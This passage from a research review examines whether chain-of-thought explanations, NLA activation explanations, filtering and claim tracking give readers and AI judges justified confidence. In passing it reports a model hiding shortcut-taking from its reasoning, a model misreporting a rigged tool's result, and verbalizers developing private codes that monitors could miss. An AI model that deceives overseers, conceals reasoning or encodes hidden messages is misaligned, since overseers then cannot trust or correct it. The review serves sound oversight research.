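People who read the AI's explanations were the most accurate and rated their understanding highest, at 4.40 out of 5, so people's sense of understanding isn't always misleading. Trust ratings didn't differ reliably between groups. The gain in accuracy is large enough to take seriously even with 20 people per group. The gain in correcting mistakes needs confirmation, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for it as for accuracy, which suggests a copying error. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

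The results probably differ between tasks because a reader can check a written argument about a logic question against the question itself, while a description of shapes in a picture is harder to check. If so, the explanation helps readers check the answer because it is a good argument. It would help just as much if it left out everything about how the model really reached the answer, even though it would then be nearly useless for understanding the model.

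Fernandes and colleagues used similar questions but found no gain from summaries. Their groups were about nine times as large, which is a reason to give their result more weight. But the two experiments tested different things, since ChatGPT-5's explanations were meant to justify an answer to the reader, while the summaries condensed the model's working. Participants in the study by Fernandes and colleagues also had less to gain, because those who saw only the answers already did better than the AI. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, the answer-only group did worse than the AI.

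### Does the format help readers find problems?

Jaewoo Lim, Sungbok Shin and Sanghyun Hong gave 50 people 27 problems with the reasoning laid out in six formats, according to Pipeline Mag's *The AI Plan You Approve Is the One You Check Least* (2026), an AI-generated news article. In the most popular format, the reasoning began with a plan and then carried it out. People marked 19.2% of correct chains in that format as mistaken, compared with 7.7% of correct chains in a plain step-by-step format. They also located errors most accurately in the plain format, at 95.5%.

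The figures suggest that people's favourite format was not the one they judged most accurately. Pipeline Mag presents them as evidence that people miss more errors in the format they prefer, but the figures are for false alarms, where readers objected to sound reasoning. The article also quotes the researchers as finding that people had high trust in their preferred formats and little willingness to check them.

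*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* summarises an experiment in which highlighting important parts of the chain of thought helped people recognise correct answers but could also make incorrect ones more persuasive.

These experiments asked people to find mistakes in the written reasoning. A little evidence suggests that readers also notice some gaps. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who looked for errors in long chains of reasoning complained mostly about length, repetition and backtracking, but one participant objected that some steps "make abrupt jumps" and connect only loosely to earlier statements. Such a jump is probably the easiest omission to notice, because the text on either side doesn't fit together. But if the reasoning leaves out that a hint swayed the model's answer, the rest of the chain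 can still fit together perfectly.

### Should users see the reasoning at all?

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that developers and users should stop asking models for reasons aimed at the user. They argue that a chain of thought reads like a person thinking aloud, which encourages readers to see the system as capable of judgement. Readers defer to it when they also believe that it knows more than they do, and decades of claims about machines outperforming experts have encouraged that belief. A partial or filtered explanation may make matters worse, because readers have to imagine the rest, which can increase their confidence.

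The user studies support some of this. Visible reasoning raised trust in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, and explanations raised confidence in the puzzle experiment. But people considerably overestimated themselves even when they saw no reasoning, and a written explanation seems to have helped them catch more mistakes on logic questions. A general rule against explanations would give up that benefit. The case for the rule is stronger in medicine, the main example Lack and colleagues use, because a patient usually can't check the argument and has to rely on how convincing it sounds.

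### AI judges can be swayed too

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade the work of other models. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested whether seeing a chain of thought helps these judges. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. Ten judges then decided whether each answer was correct, once from the answer alone and once with the chain of thought.

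When Qwen3-8B judged these answers itself, it passed 57.8% of them without the chain and 88.0% with it. The overall pass rate doesn't distinguish between passing wrong answers and rejecting right ones, so the table shows the results recalculated separately for wrong and right answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with chain | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with chain |
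|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Seeing the chain made the weakest of these judges accept almost every answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted far fewer wrong answers, apparently because they found real errors in the chains, but they also rejected many more correct answers. A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, so a judge that rejects every answer with a flawed chain will reject some correct ones.

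All the judges, including the stronger ones, passed more answers after reading chains written by DeepSeek-V3.1. Tu and colleagues suspect that this model's reasoning looks plausible even when its answer is wrong. Current judges may do better, because the judges in the study gave verdicts without first reasoning in writing and are all well behind today's best models.

In another experiment, Tu and colleagues tested how much judges depend on smooth writing by adding four true but irrelevant statements to each chain, such as the time the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. With the statements at the beginning, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. With the same kind of statements at the end, it fell only to 39.2%. The answers hadn't changed and the added statements were accurate, so the judge was reacting at least partly to the interruption. This sensitivity might help a judge notice a clumsy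 gap in the reasoning, but not an omission that leaves the text reading smoothly.

### How judges score reasoning with steps removed

Unlike the experiments described so far, *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) varied how much was left out of the explanations shown to AI judges. Mittal and Arike started with 450 solutions to competition maths problems, in which human checkers had approved every step. They then deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution, from 30% to 90% of the way through. In a solution of the median length, 13 steps, the heaviest deletion removes six.

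Three judges scored each shortened solution for coverage from 0 to 4, where 4 means the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. GPT-4.1 produced reference scores using the complete solution and the deleted steps.

| Middle steps deleted | Reference score | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.75 | 3.90 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.63 | 3.86 |
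| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.26 | 3.67 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 2.91 | 3.29 |

The judges gave lower scores when more steps were deleted, but between the lightest and the heaviest deletion, their scores fell only about half to two-thirds as much as the reference score. With 70% of the middle steps gone, more than half of each judge's scores were still 3 or higher. The judges were also poor at telling which solutions had lost the most. Their scores correlated only weakly with the reference scores, at 0.33 or less, and DeepSeek-V3.1's showed almost no correlation when the deletions were light.

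The most informative comparison is between the scores GPT-4.1 gave with and without a list of the deleted steps. At the heaviest deletion, it scored the same shortened solutions 0.78 points higher on the same scale when it didn't have the list. People shown a pruned fault tree made a similar mistake by giving too little weight to the missing branches. However, the list may also have prompted GPT-4.1 to mark the solutions down too much. Mittal and Arike had no human scores to determine which set was more accurate.

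Some generous scores could also be reasonable, because the scale requires only the reasoning needed to reach the answer, and a judge may think a line of simple algebra can be left out. The experiment used only maths problems and one prompt for the task, and a better prompt might help.

Judges seemed to detect illogical steps more easily than missing ones. In a separate test, Mittal and Arike replaced one step with a subtly illogical version and asked the same judges whether it followed from the steps before it. The judges caught 83% to 95% of the altered steps, but also rejected 10% to 30% of sound ones. Answering yes or no about one step is simpler than scoring a whole solution, so these results aren't directly comparable with those for missing steps.

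An attentive reader could in principle find the gaps in these shortened solutions by checking whether each line follows from the last. An influence that the model never wrote down is harder to find because it may not leave such a gap. The scores therefore probably understate how hard it is to judge whether a chain of reasoning includes everything that shaped the answer.

### Mistaking silence for evidence

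Suppose an AI judge reads the explanation of the bakery's loan refusal and has to decide whether the owner's postcode affected the decision. The explanation lists only four of the ten influences, and the postcode isn't one of them, so the judge should answer that it doesn't know. It could safely answer no if the explanation listed all ten.

In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make this distinction, using records and lists instead of chains of thought. One question asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and none of the titles shown contain it. If the titles come from the official index of the whole conference, the right answer is no. If they are the top 20 results of a keyword search, or a complete index of only one part of the conference, the right answer is "unknown". The titles shown are the same each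 time, so the model has to consider what the source covers.

With a plain prompt, the models often treated inadequate evidence as complete. Qwen3.5-9B gave a definite no in 37% of the cases where the answer was unknown, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41% and Gemma-4-12B in 76%. They did worst when they had to infer how much a source covered from the type of source it was. They usually recognised when such a source was complete, but when it was partial they gave the right answer no more than 28% of the time, even when the prompt explained the rule.

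Min and colleagues also had the models write down what the question covered, what the evidence covered, and whether the evidence was enough. When the final answer was wrong, the models' first mistake was most often in their description of what the evidence covered. This suggests that the models had more trouble recognising that a source was partial than working out what followed from it. The pattern also appeared with real conference proceedings, although its size varied a lot between models and prompts.

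These results don't directly show how a model would read a chain of thought, and they come from small or inexpensive models. But a chain of thought is at least as likely to mislead in this way, because it almost never states how much of the reasoning it covers. AI judges can do much better when they know what to look for, as o3 did in METR's experiment with clues. But when an influence can affect an answer without any written reasoning, a judge looking for it still has to decide what its absence from the chain means.

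Explaining the rule to the models reduced the rate of unjustified "no" answers to 27% for Qwen, 13% for Claude Haiku and 45% for Gemma. Telling them to answer "unknown" when in doubt brought Qwen's rate down further, to 13%, but Qwen then also answered "unknown" in 31% of cases where the evidence was complete, up from 13% with the rule alone. An overseer who gives a judge this kind of instruction therefore needs to test the judge on complete accounts as well as partial ones, because it may simply have become more reluctant to answer.

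## Does removing unintelligible output reduce false confidence?

Most omissions are invisible in the text, which is one reason people and AI judges overlook them. Unintelligible output is an exception, because readers who reach a passage nobody can read can at least tell that they are missing something. Developers can train a model to write readably, delete or rewrite the unreadable parts afterwards, or reject any explanation that contains them. All three leave text that is easier to read, but no published experiment appears to have compared readers' confidence with and without these remedies. We can only infer their effect on confidence from how each one changes the text and how readers behave in other experiments.

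### What unintelligible output looks like

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 learned to write phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", according to a comment on the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours*. The commenter thinks o3's style drifted because nothing in its training rewarded it for writing like a person. Other passages are unreadable only because they are in the wrong language. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switches to Chinese, whatever language the user wrote in.

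NLA explanations are rarely complete nonsense, but their prose can be very odd. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot. One NLA explanation of the next activation included the phrase "it's what he'd eat it", but also conveyed that the model planned to end the couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, rebuilt the activation from the edited text, and used the difference to steer the model. The rhyme changed about half the time. The clumsy text therefore contained information that affected what the model wrote, and a filter for bad writing might have removed it.

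Whether a passage is legible depends on the reader. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* scores legibility for the person who wrote the prompt. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) instead measures how useful a chain of thought is to a weaker model, and finds that chains from the highest-performing models were among the least useful. Automatic graders also introduce errors. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* discusses this problem and the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models.

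It isn't clear how common unreadable reasoning is in current models. *A Pragmatic Way* scored five models from 2025 on difficult tasks, and their average legibility ranged from 97% to almost 100%. More recently, Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that Google describes Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as legible, while OpenAI has disclosed a substantial fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability. Monitorability also depends on how much a model leaves unwritten, so the fall doesn't show that Astra's text is harder to read. Better evidence of unreadable reasoning comes from an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents, which printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Davies and Bearman presume that OpenAI added these because readers would have struggled with the originals.

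### Filtering the bakery's explanation

In the bakery example, the model wrote down seven of the ten facts behind its refusal, but three of those seven were garbled fragments. The bank could show this explanation to its loan officer in several ways.

| Version | What the officer sees | Readable pieces | Completeness for the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Four facts and three garbled fragments | 4 of 7 | 4 of 10 |
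| Silently filtered | Four facts | 4 of 4 | 4 of 10 |
| Filtered with a count | Four facts and a note: "3 of 7 removed" | 4 of 4 | 4 of 10 |
| Rejected | No explanation | – | 0 of 10 |

Deleting the fragments can therefore change only what the officer believes about the explanation, for better or worse.

The argument for deleting unintelligible fragments is that readers may read meaning into them. Suppose the fragment "flood flood illusions till" stands for the bakery's low cash reserves. The officer might decide that the model was worried about flooding. Without the fragment, the officer would know no more about the cash reserves but wouldn't have that false belief. Every participant in the music recommender study by Kulesza and colleagues invented inputs of this kind, which shows that readers fill gaps. The study didn't include garbled text, however, so it doesn't show whether fragments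 make them do it more.

Rewriting the fragments may only shift the guessing from the reader to an AI model. A model that rewrites "flood flood illusions till" as a sentence can also guess that it is about flooding, and that guess will look as reliable as the four facts the original model stated clearly. OpenAI's practice of printing the interpretation next to the original is safer, because readers can see which sentences are interpretations and how little of the original text supports some of them.

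The case against deletion is that it hides a visible sign that something is missing. Davies and Bearman point out that anyone who inspects non-standard text can see the problem immediately. Suppose the officer assumes that the readable share of the page is also the share of the model's reasoning that the page explains. With the raw version, the officer would claim to understand 57% of the reasoning (4 of 7), and with the silently filtered version 100%. The officer's tested understanding in the original example was 50%:

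over-trust with the raw version = 57% − 50% = 7 percentage points

over-trust with the silently filtered version = 100% − 50% = 50 percentage points

Nobody knows whether readers really judge explanations this way, so these figures only illustrate how a cleaner page could raise confidence without improving understanding.

*A Pragmatic Way* shows that a chain of thought can stay legible while its coverage falls. The researchers damaged chains of thought that had led to correct answers. When they encoded the text or rewrote it in an invented language, legibility fell to between 0% and 50%, depending on the severity. When they deleted paragraphs or an important step, coverage fell significantly, but the remaining text often kept a high legibility score. The rater was an AI model, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react. But it does mean that a company could delete the unreadable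 parts of a chain, report an excellent legibility score for the rest, and leave the reader with no more of the reasoning than before.

Other experiments suggest that deleting unintelligible output would raise confidence, and that the increase would sometimes be justified. GPT-4o accepted far fewer answers when Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, so an interruption can lower trust for a poor reason. But when people in the study by Palod and colleagues called the accompanying chain of reasoning unhelpful, most of the answers were wrong. If people are wary of text they can't follow, deleting it would remove some justified doubts along with the unjustified ones.

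A count such as "3 of 7 removed" avoids the projection problem and keeps the warning. But the officer may still conclude that the page covers four-sevenths of the reasoning, when it covers only four-tenths, because the count leaves out the three facts that the model never wrote down. The number of deletions is therefore only a minimum for how much is missing.

### Training a model to write readably

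NLA training relies on the warm start and the style penalty to prevent unreadable text rather than clean it up afterwards. In some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs without the warm start, the explanations degenerated into garbled text even as the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose. Their later NLAs avoided this, but writing quality still declined steadily over training.

Some of that decline may be avoidable. The researchers had been applying a logarithm to the verbalizer's reward to limit the effect of very large errors, but a later change to their method made this unnecessary. In informal experiments without the logarithm, explanations with the same FVE were much better written and more coherent, though training was slower and scores on some other tests were slightly lower. This suggests that an NLA's explanations can sometimes become more readable without losing information.

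However, more readable explanations aren't necessarily more accurate. The NLAs' explanations contained false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. The training also gives the verbalizer no way to show that it has left something out. It writes something for every activation, so if the most important content can't be put into words, a reader may get fluent sentences about something else and have no reason to suspect a gap.

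A model can meet a demand for readable chains of thought by stating its reasoning more clearly or by writing less of it. In the bakery example, rewriting the three garbled facts as plain sentences would raise completeness from 4 to 7 out of 10 for the officer. Leaving them out would keep completeness at 4 for the officer and lower it from 7 to 4 for an expert who could have decoded the fragments. Both pages would get full marks for legibility.

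For this reason, *A Pragmatic Way* advises developers not to use its legibility and coverage scores as training targets, since a measure tends to become less reliable once a system learns to maximise it. Google's training run shows how this can happen, because mentions of shortcuts fell but signs of shortcuts did not. That run put pressure on the content of the reasoning, not its style, so a mild reward for ordinary language might do less harm. But developers who use such a reward would need to check that the model hasn't stopped writing down the parts that are hard to express.

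### What a tidy rewrite removes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs hide information in their wording (steganography). They changed the text of explanations in several ways, gave the new text to the reconstructor, and measured how much the FVE fell. Their tests also show what can happen when someone tidies up an explanation.

| Change to the explanation | What should survive | Effect on FVE |
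|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the snippets | Every statement, in a new order | Small drop |
| Paraphrase | The meaning, in new words | Small drop |
| Translate into French | The meaning, in another language | Small drop |
| Rewrite for coherence | A consistent account, without contradictory claims | Substantial drop |
| Summarise in two or three sentences | The main points | Substantial drop |

A coherence rewrite strips out contradictory claims, and a summary cuts most of the detail. Both remove information that anyone could have read in the original, so the reconstructor should do worse even if the original contains no hidden code. For this reason, the researchers don't treat the two substantial drops as evidence of a code, though the drops may have grown later in training, which could suggest one. If the NLA had hidden much information in its exact wording, paraphrase and translation should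 have destroyed it too.

The researchers call this "little evidence" of steganography, which seems right, but the tests can't rule out every kind of code. A code that depended on which claims appear together could survive paraphrase and translation but disappear in a coherence rewrite. Davies and Bearman recommend a similar test for chains of thought, in which researchers reword the chain and check whether the model's performance drops, but it would also miss this kind of code.

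Under either interpretation, the result suggests that filtering explanations can remove accurate information. The contradictions that make an NLA explanation hard to read also helped the reconstructor, so at least some of them probably reflected something in the activation. In one of the researchers' tests, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The NLA explanations described the model as weighing both odd and even answers without committing to either. An editor trying to make such an explanation consistent might keep only one of them, and the reader would then believe that the model had already decided.

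Contradictions can also come from confabulation, in which case removing them could make an explanation more accurate. But distinguishing a false claim from a true one that sounds out of place requires evidence about the individual claims, and a rewrite for coherence uses only the text.

### Were the unreadable chains any use?

If illegible text in a chain of thought did nothing, deleting it would only deprive the reader of a warning sign. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), by a researcher who posts as Jozdien, argued that models do make some use of it. Part of the paper's evidence is now in doubt. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of its main experiments with a different company running the model.

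In both experiments, DeepSeek-R1 answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, without the usual answer choices, and GPT-4o rated how illegible its reasoning was. The original experiment used the provider Targon, while nostalgebraist used Novita.

| Provider | Average illegibility (higher is worse) | Chains scoring 7 or more | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
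| Targon | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita | 2.3 | None | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partially correct. Novita's chains were far more readable, and R1 gave fewer wrong answers there. The difference was largest on the questions where Targon's chains were least legible: 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Most of the gibberish therefore seems to have come from a faulty set-up at Targon rather than from the way R1 reasons.

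Jozdien found this convincing and accepted that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its conclusions. Jozdien also reported feedback that the grader had sometimes given high illegibility scores to text that was readable but hard to follow. The two still differ somewhat on how much the gibberish contributed. It did worse than readable reasoning would have, but Jozdien notes that it could still have been better than nothing. In a separate test of 100 questions with 100 samples each, Jozdien found very little overall relationship between legibility and correct answers, although legible chains did better on some questions and worse on others. For now, nobody can safely assume that an unreadable passage is either essential or useless.

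The failed replication is also a good argument against silent deletion. Of the 60 Targon chains that scored 7 or more, 42 led to wrong answers. Rejecting all 60 would have lowered the share of wrong answers from 40% to about 33%, but switching providers lowered it to 29% without discarding anything. Deleting the gibberish from each chain while keeping the answers would have left the share at 40% and removed the clearest sign that the system was broken.

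### Rejecting what nobody can read

Unreadable reasoning was a sign of wrong answers in Targon's case because something had damaged the model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found a similar pattern in latent reasoning models, which never write out their reasoning. These models instead feed their final-layer activations back in as input several times before answering. The researchers trained small latent reasoning models with two existing methods, Coconut and CODI, and tried to recover a written solution to arithmetic problems from the activations.

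1. Convert each activation into a ranked list of tokens, and take the highest-ranked whole number as the result of that step.
2. Find calculations that would produce this number from the numbers in the question or from earlier steps.
3. Change a number in the question and check whether the step's result changes as the calculation predicts. Try this three times.
4. Work backwards from the final answer to assemble a complete solution. The solution counts as verified only if every step passes.

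In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. One activation gave the number 17, which could have come from 22 − 5 or, less sensibly, from 5 + 22 − 10, since 10 also appears in the question. When the researchers changed the 5 to a 6, the result became 16, which fits the first calculation. The second would have given 18.

The method worked best on Coconut with GPT-2 Small. It found a verified solution behind 93% of that model's correct answers when each step had to pass only one of three checks, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The figures for wrong answers were up to 62 percentage points lower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model may skip steps on the problems it gets wrong, which would make mistakes more likely.

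According to the abstract, the method produces verified solutions for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. That is clearly true of the best model, but the same method trained on a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, produced verified solutions up to 49 points less often. The results section is more cautious, stating that the method succeeds "nearly a majority of the time" on correct answers.

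Suppose an overseer accepts only answers with a verified solution. Under the most lenient standard, at least 31% of the best model's wrong answers would pass, because 93 − 62 = 31. The model answered about a third of the full test set correctly. If that rate also held for the problems in this experiment, the overseer would accept about 31 correct answers and at least 21 wrong ones out of every 100, so at most 60% of the accepted answers would be correct. By the same calculation, at most 87% would be correct under the strictest standard, but the overseer would also reject a third of the correct answers. Rejecting answers without a verified solution would therefore considerably raise the share of accepted answers that are correct, but many could still be wrong.

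Rejection also changes which problems are left. In a related test, the researchers looked for known correct solutions in the best model's activations. When the model had answered correctly, they found one for 99% of two-step problems but only 38% of five-step problems. An overseer who rejected the rest would lose most of the hard problems but few of the easy ones. Anyone who then studied only the accepted cases would overestimate how accurate the model is and how easy it is to understand. This creates a second kind of false confidence, in the model as a whole, even if trust in each accepted answer becomes more justified.

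Some of the rejected answers would come from ordinary reasoning that the method failed to recognise. For example, it can miss a number that spans more than one token, and the search for known solutions can miss a valid shortcut. To avoid such problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used only 460 of the 1,319 test problems in the verification experiment. Both training methods also taught the models from written solutions, so a model that learned latent reasoning another way might be much harder to read.

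The published legibility scores for ordinary chains of thought have a similar bias. *A Pragmatic Way* scores only chains that lead to correct answers, because hard tasks can confuse a model and produce poor reasoning, and the score would then measure ability as well as clarity. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish the same kind of score, again for tasks the model solves. This is a sensible way to track whether a model's style is drifting, but the average leaves out wrong answers, where readers most need to know whether the reasoning is legible.

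If the bank rejects unreadable explanations, it should therefore record how many it rejects and have someone examine a sample of those cases by other means. Rejection helps only if the bank also treats an unreadable explanation as a reason to doubt the answer and sends the application to a person. If it withholds the explanation but still refuses the bakery's loan, the officer has less information than before and the decision is no safer.

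## Does tracking separate claims reduce false confidence?

Claim tracking splits an explanation into separate statements and tests each one, whereas filtering and rejection judge an explanation by whether anyone can read it. Testing each statement can show readers which ones to doubt, which should reduce over-trust in explanations full of invented detail. But readers still can't see what an explanation leaves out, because claim tracking tests only the statements it contains. The main experiments, which concern NLAs, tested the explanations but didn't measure how confident readers were in them.

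### How claim tracking works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the following procedure to their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6.

1. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracts the claims about the input text that someone could check.
2. It judges whether the text supports each claim.
3. It records how specific each claim is. A claim can state a theme (the text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty), name an entity (the text mentions a figure called Jungjong) or give a detail, such as an alleged quotation.
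4. The NLA translates the activations at the last ten tokens of the text. The researchers count how many of the nine earlier explanations repeat a claim from the final one.
5. The researchers delete the claim, rebuild the activation from the remaining text, and measure how much the error grows.

The record for an NLA explanation of the bakery's loan application might look like this. The entries are invented, but they follow the pattern the researchers found.

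| Claim | Supported by the text? | Level | Repeats at nine earlier positions | Error after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text is a loan application | Yes | Theme | 9 | Much higher |
| The rent is high | Yes | Detail | 4 | Slightly higher |
| The owner trained in Lyon | No | Detail | 0 | Unchanged |

The text supported 64% of thematic claims, 28% of claims about entities and 24% of claims about details. False claims were usually still related to the text. Claims that recurred at several positions were more often true. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims damaged it more than deleting unrelated ones. However, these effects were noisy in individual texts, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

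They therefore advise readers to look for themes and to give a specific claim more weight if it recurs. This is sensible advice for avoiding false claims, but a reader who ignores every claim that appears only once can miss true ones, possibly including the most important. When Claude Opus 4.6 misreported the rigged tool's result, the references to deception appeared only at the token where it gave its answer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that, for models trained to keep a word secret, NLAs mentioned the word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else.

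All these results concern claims about the input text. Nobody can check a claim about the model's thinking in the same way, so the advice relies on the assumption that the results also hold for such claims.

### How many claims does the text support?

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge read the source text, split each explanation into claims and marked each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It had to quote the source to mark a claim as supported or contradicted. The judge marked between 76% and 93% of the claims as unsupported or contradicted, depending on the NLA.

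In one case, the source text included a singer's stage name and real name. The explanation correctly described the text as being about someone's real name but gave three different names, all wrong. Readers would know to distrust the names if they saw the contradiction, but might not if they saw only one name.

These percentages probably overstate how much is false. A correct statement about what the model was planning could count as unsupported, because the plan wouldn't be in the source text. The explanations also contained a lot of usable information. When another judge saw only an explanation and had to pick the true continuation of the source from ten options, it was right at least 96% of the time. Someone who rejected every explanation whose claims were mostly unsupported would lose that information.

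Studies disagree on whether training makes confabulation worse. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs, but when Lek and colleagues used the same training method on three smaller open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Differences in the models or the judges could explain the conflicting results. Neither study found that better reconstruction made the claims more reliable.

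Lek and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is that the reconstructor has to output a single best guess, so the verbalizer isn't rewarded for some kinds of useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that narrows this to north or south rules out half the possibilities. But the average of north and south is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer gets no reward.

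The alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation. Training rewards the verbalizer for narrowing that range, even if the average stays the same. The table shows the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted.

| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Rerun of the same recipe | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
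| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful to the judge as the reruns' explanations. This is an improvement, but the source still didn't support most of the claims.

### Does the reconstruction depend on each claim?

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) examined whether a claim makes any difference to the rebuilt activation. It audited 1,517 specific claims that the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B generated from ordinary web text.

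The audit first scores the whole explanation by the cosine between the original and rebuilt activations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The chance level is the average cosine between the rebuilt activation and activations other than its original.

normalised score r = (cosine − chance) / (1 − chance)

With a cosine of 0.6 and a chance level of 0.2, r is 0.5, which is halfway between chance and a perfect match. Next, a language model changes one claim to a false alternative, such as "the rent is high" to "the rent is low", and leaves everything else alone.

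grounding of claim c = r(original) − r(c altered)

If r falls from 0.84 to 0.76, the grounding is 0.08. Dingeto counts a claim as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold, such as 0.05.

The edits have to change only the claim. Only 68.4% of the first editing model's edits were valid. Most of the invalid ones also rewrote the text around the claim, which made grounding look about seven times as common. Dingeto therefore switched to a model whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

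A claim can be grounded or ungrounded and, independently, true or false, which gives four groups. The examples come from Dingeto's toy stories, which are described more fully below. In the story used here, Mia is in a forest with a compass, then juggles and finds a bead.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The reconstruction uses an accurate claim ("forest", grounding 0.32) | The reconstruction uses an inaccurate claim ("market", 0.10) |
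| Not grounded | The claim is accurate, but changing it hardly matters ("Mia", 0.01) | The claim is invented and has no effect ("shell", 0.00) |

An ungrounded claim can therefore be true, and can even be the most useful part of an explanation. Šekrst and Geld argue that a reconstructor may identify an activation without using the words that describe what it does. So deleting every ungrounded claim would not necessarily make an explanation more accurate.

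### Why a score of 0.84 can coexist with 2% grounding

The Qwen explanations had an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of their 1,517 specific claims (about 32) were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. That share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

Both results make sense if the reconstructor relies mainly on an explanation's general meaning. Dingeto tested this by changing the text in several ways.

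| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Mask function words, such as "the" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

Rewording the explanation had little effect on the score, but removing the content words lowered it sharply. Changing "the rent is high" to "the rent is low" still leaves an explanation about a bakery that wants a loan, and that may be almost all the information needed for the reconstruction.

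The 2% figure is a lower bound because the test often misses information that is there. In a control experiment where Dingeto knew the activation contained a certain topic, reconstruction identified the topic only 28% of the time. If the test missed specific claims equally often, the true figure would be closer to 7.5%. This estimate is rough because the control used a different kind of edit. The test could also miss a fact that the explanation states or implies more than once, since changing one mention leaves the others.

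Low sensitivity is only part of the explanation, because many of the details weren't readable in the activation at all. Dingeto trained probes on single activations, and they closed about 18% of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy for the general topic, but only 6% for specific facts. For 316 false claims whose correct detail fits in a single token, Dingeto also used the logit lens to look for that token. It was among the 50 highest-ranked tokens in 0.6% of cases at the layer the NLA reads, and in 10.1% at a much later layer.

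The verbalizer apparently fills in details it has little or no information about. This is a serious source of over-trust, because specific names and numbers make an explanation seem to draw on detailed knowledge of the model's state. Better writing or a better-trained verbalizer couldn't fix this, since neither can recover a detail missing from the activation. The model may still have used that detail, but an auditor would have to look for it at another position or layer.

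### When false claims carry information

Grounded but false claims are the strangest of the four kinds, because the reconstruction depends on something untrue. To study them, Dingeto trained small models on stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so that every true detail was known. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA reads an activation taken after the first three have appeared but before the last two.

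In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false phrases that the reconstructor has learned to use as signals. For example, the word "market" might help it rebuild the activation for a story set in a forest. In one run, the code was in a part of the explanation about events that hadn't happened yet, which the activation couldn't contain.

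Dingeto identified these codes by switching to a reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's explanations. The share of grounded claims in the coded parts of the explanations fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor. Someone who had only the original verbalizer and reconstructor could have mistaken the false claims for evidence about the activation, because changing them made the reconstruction worse.

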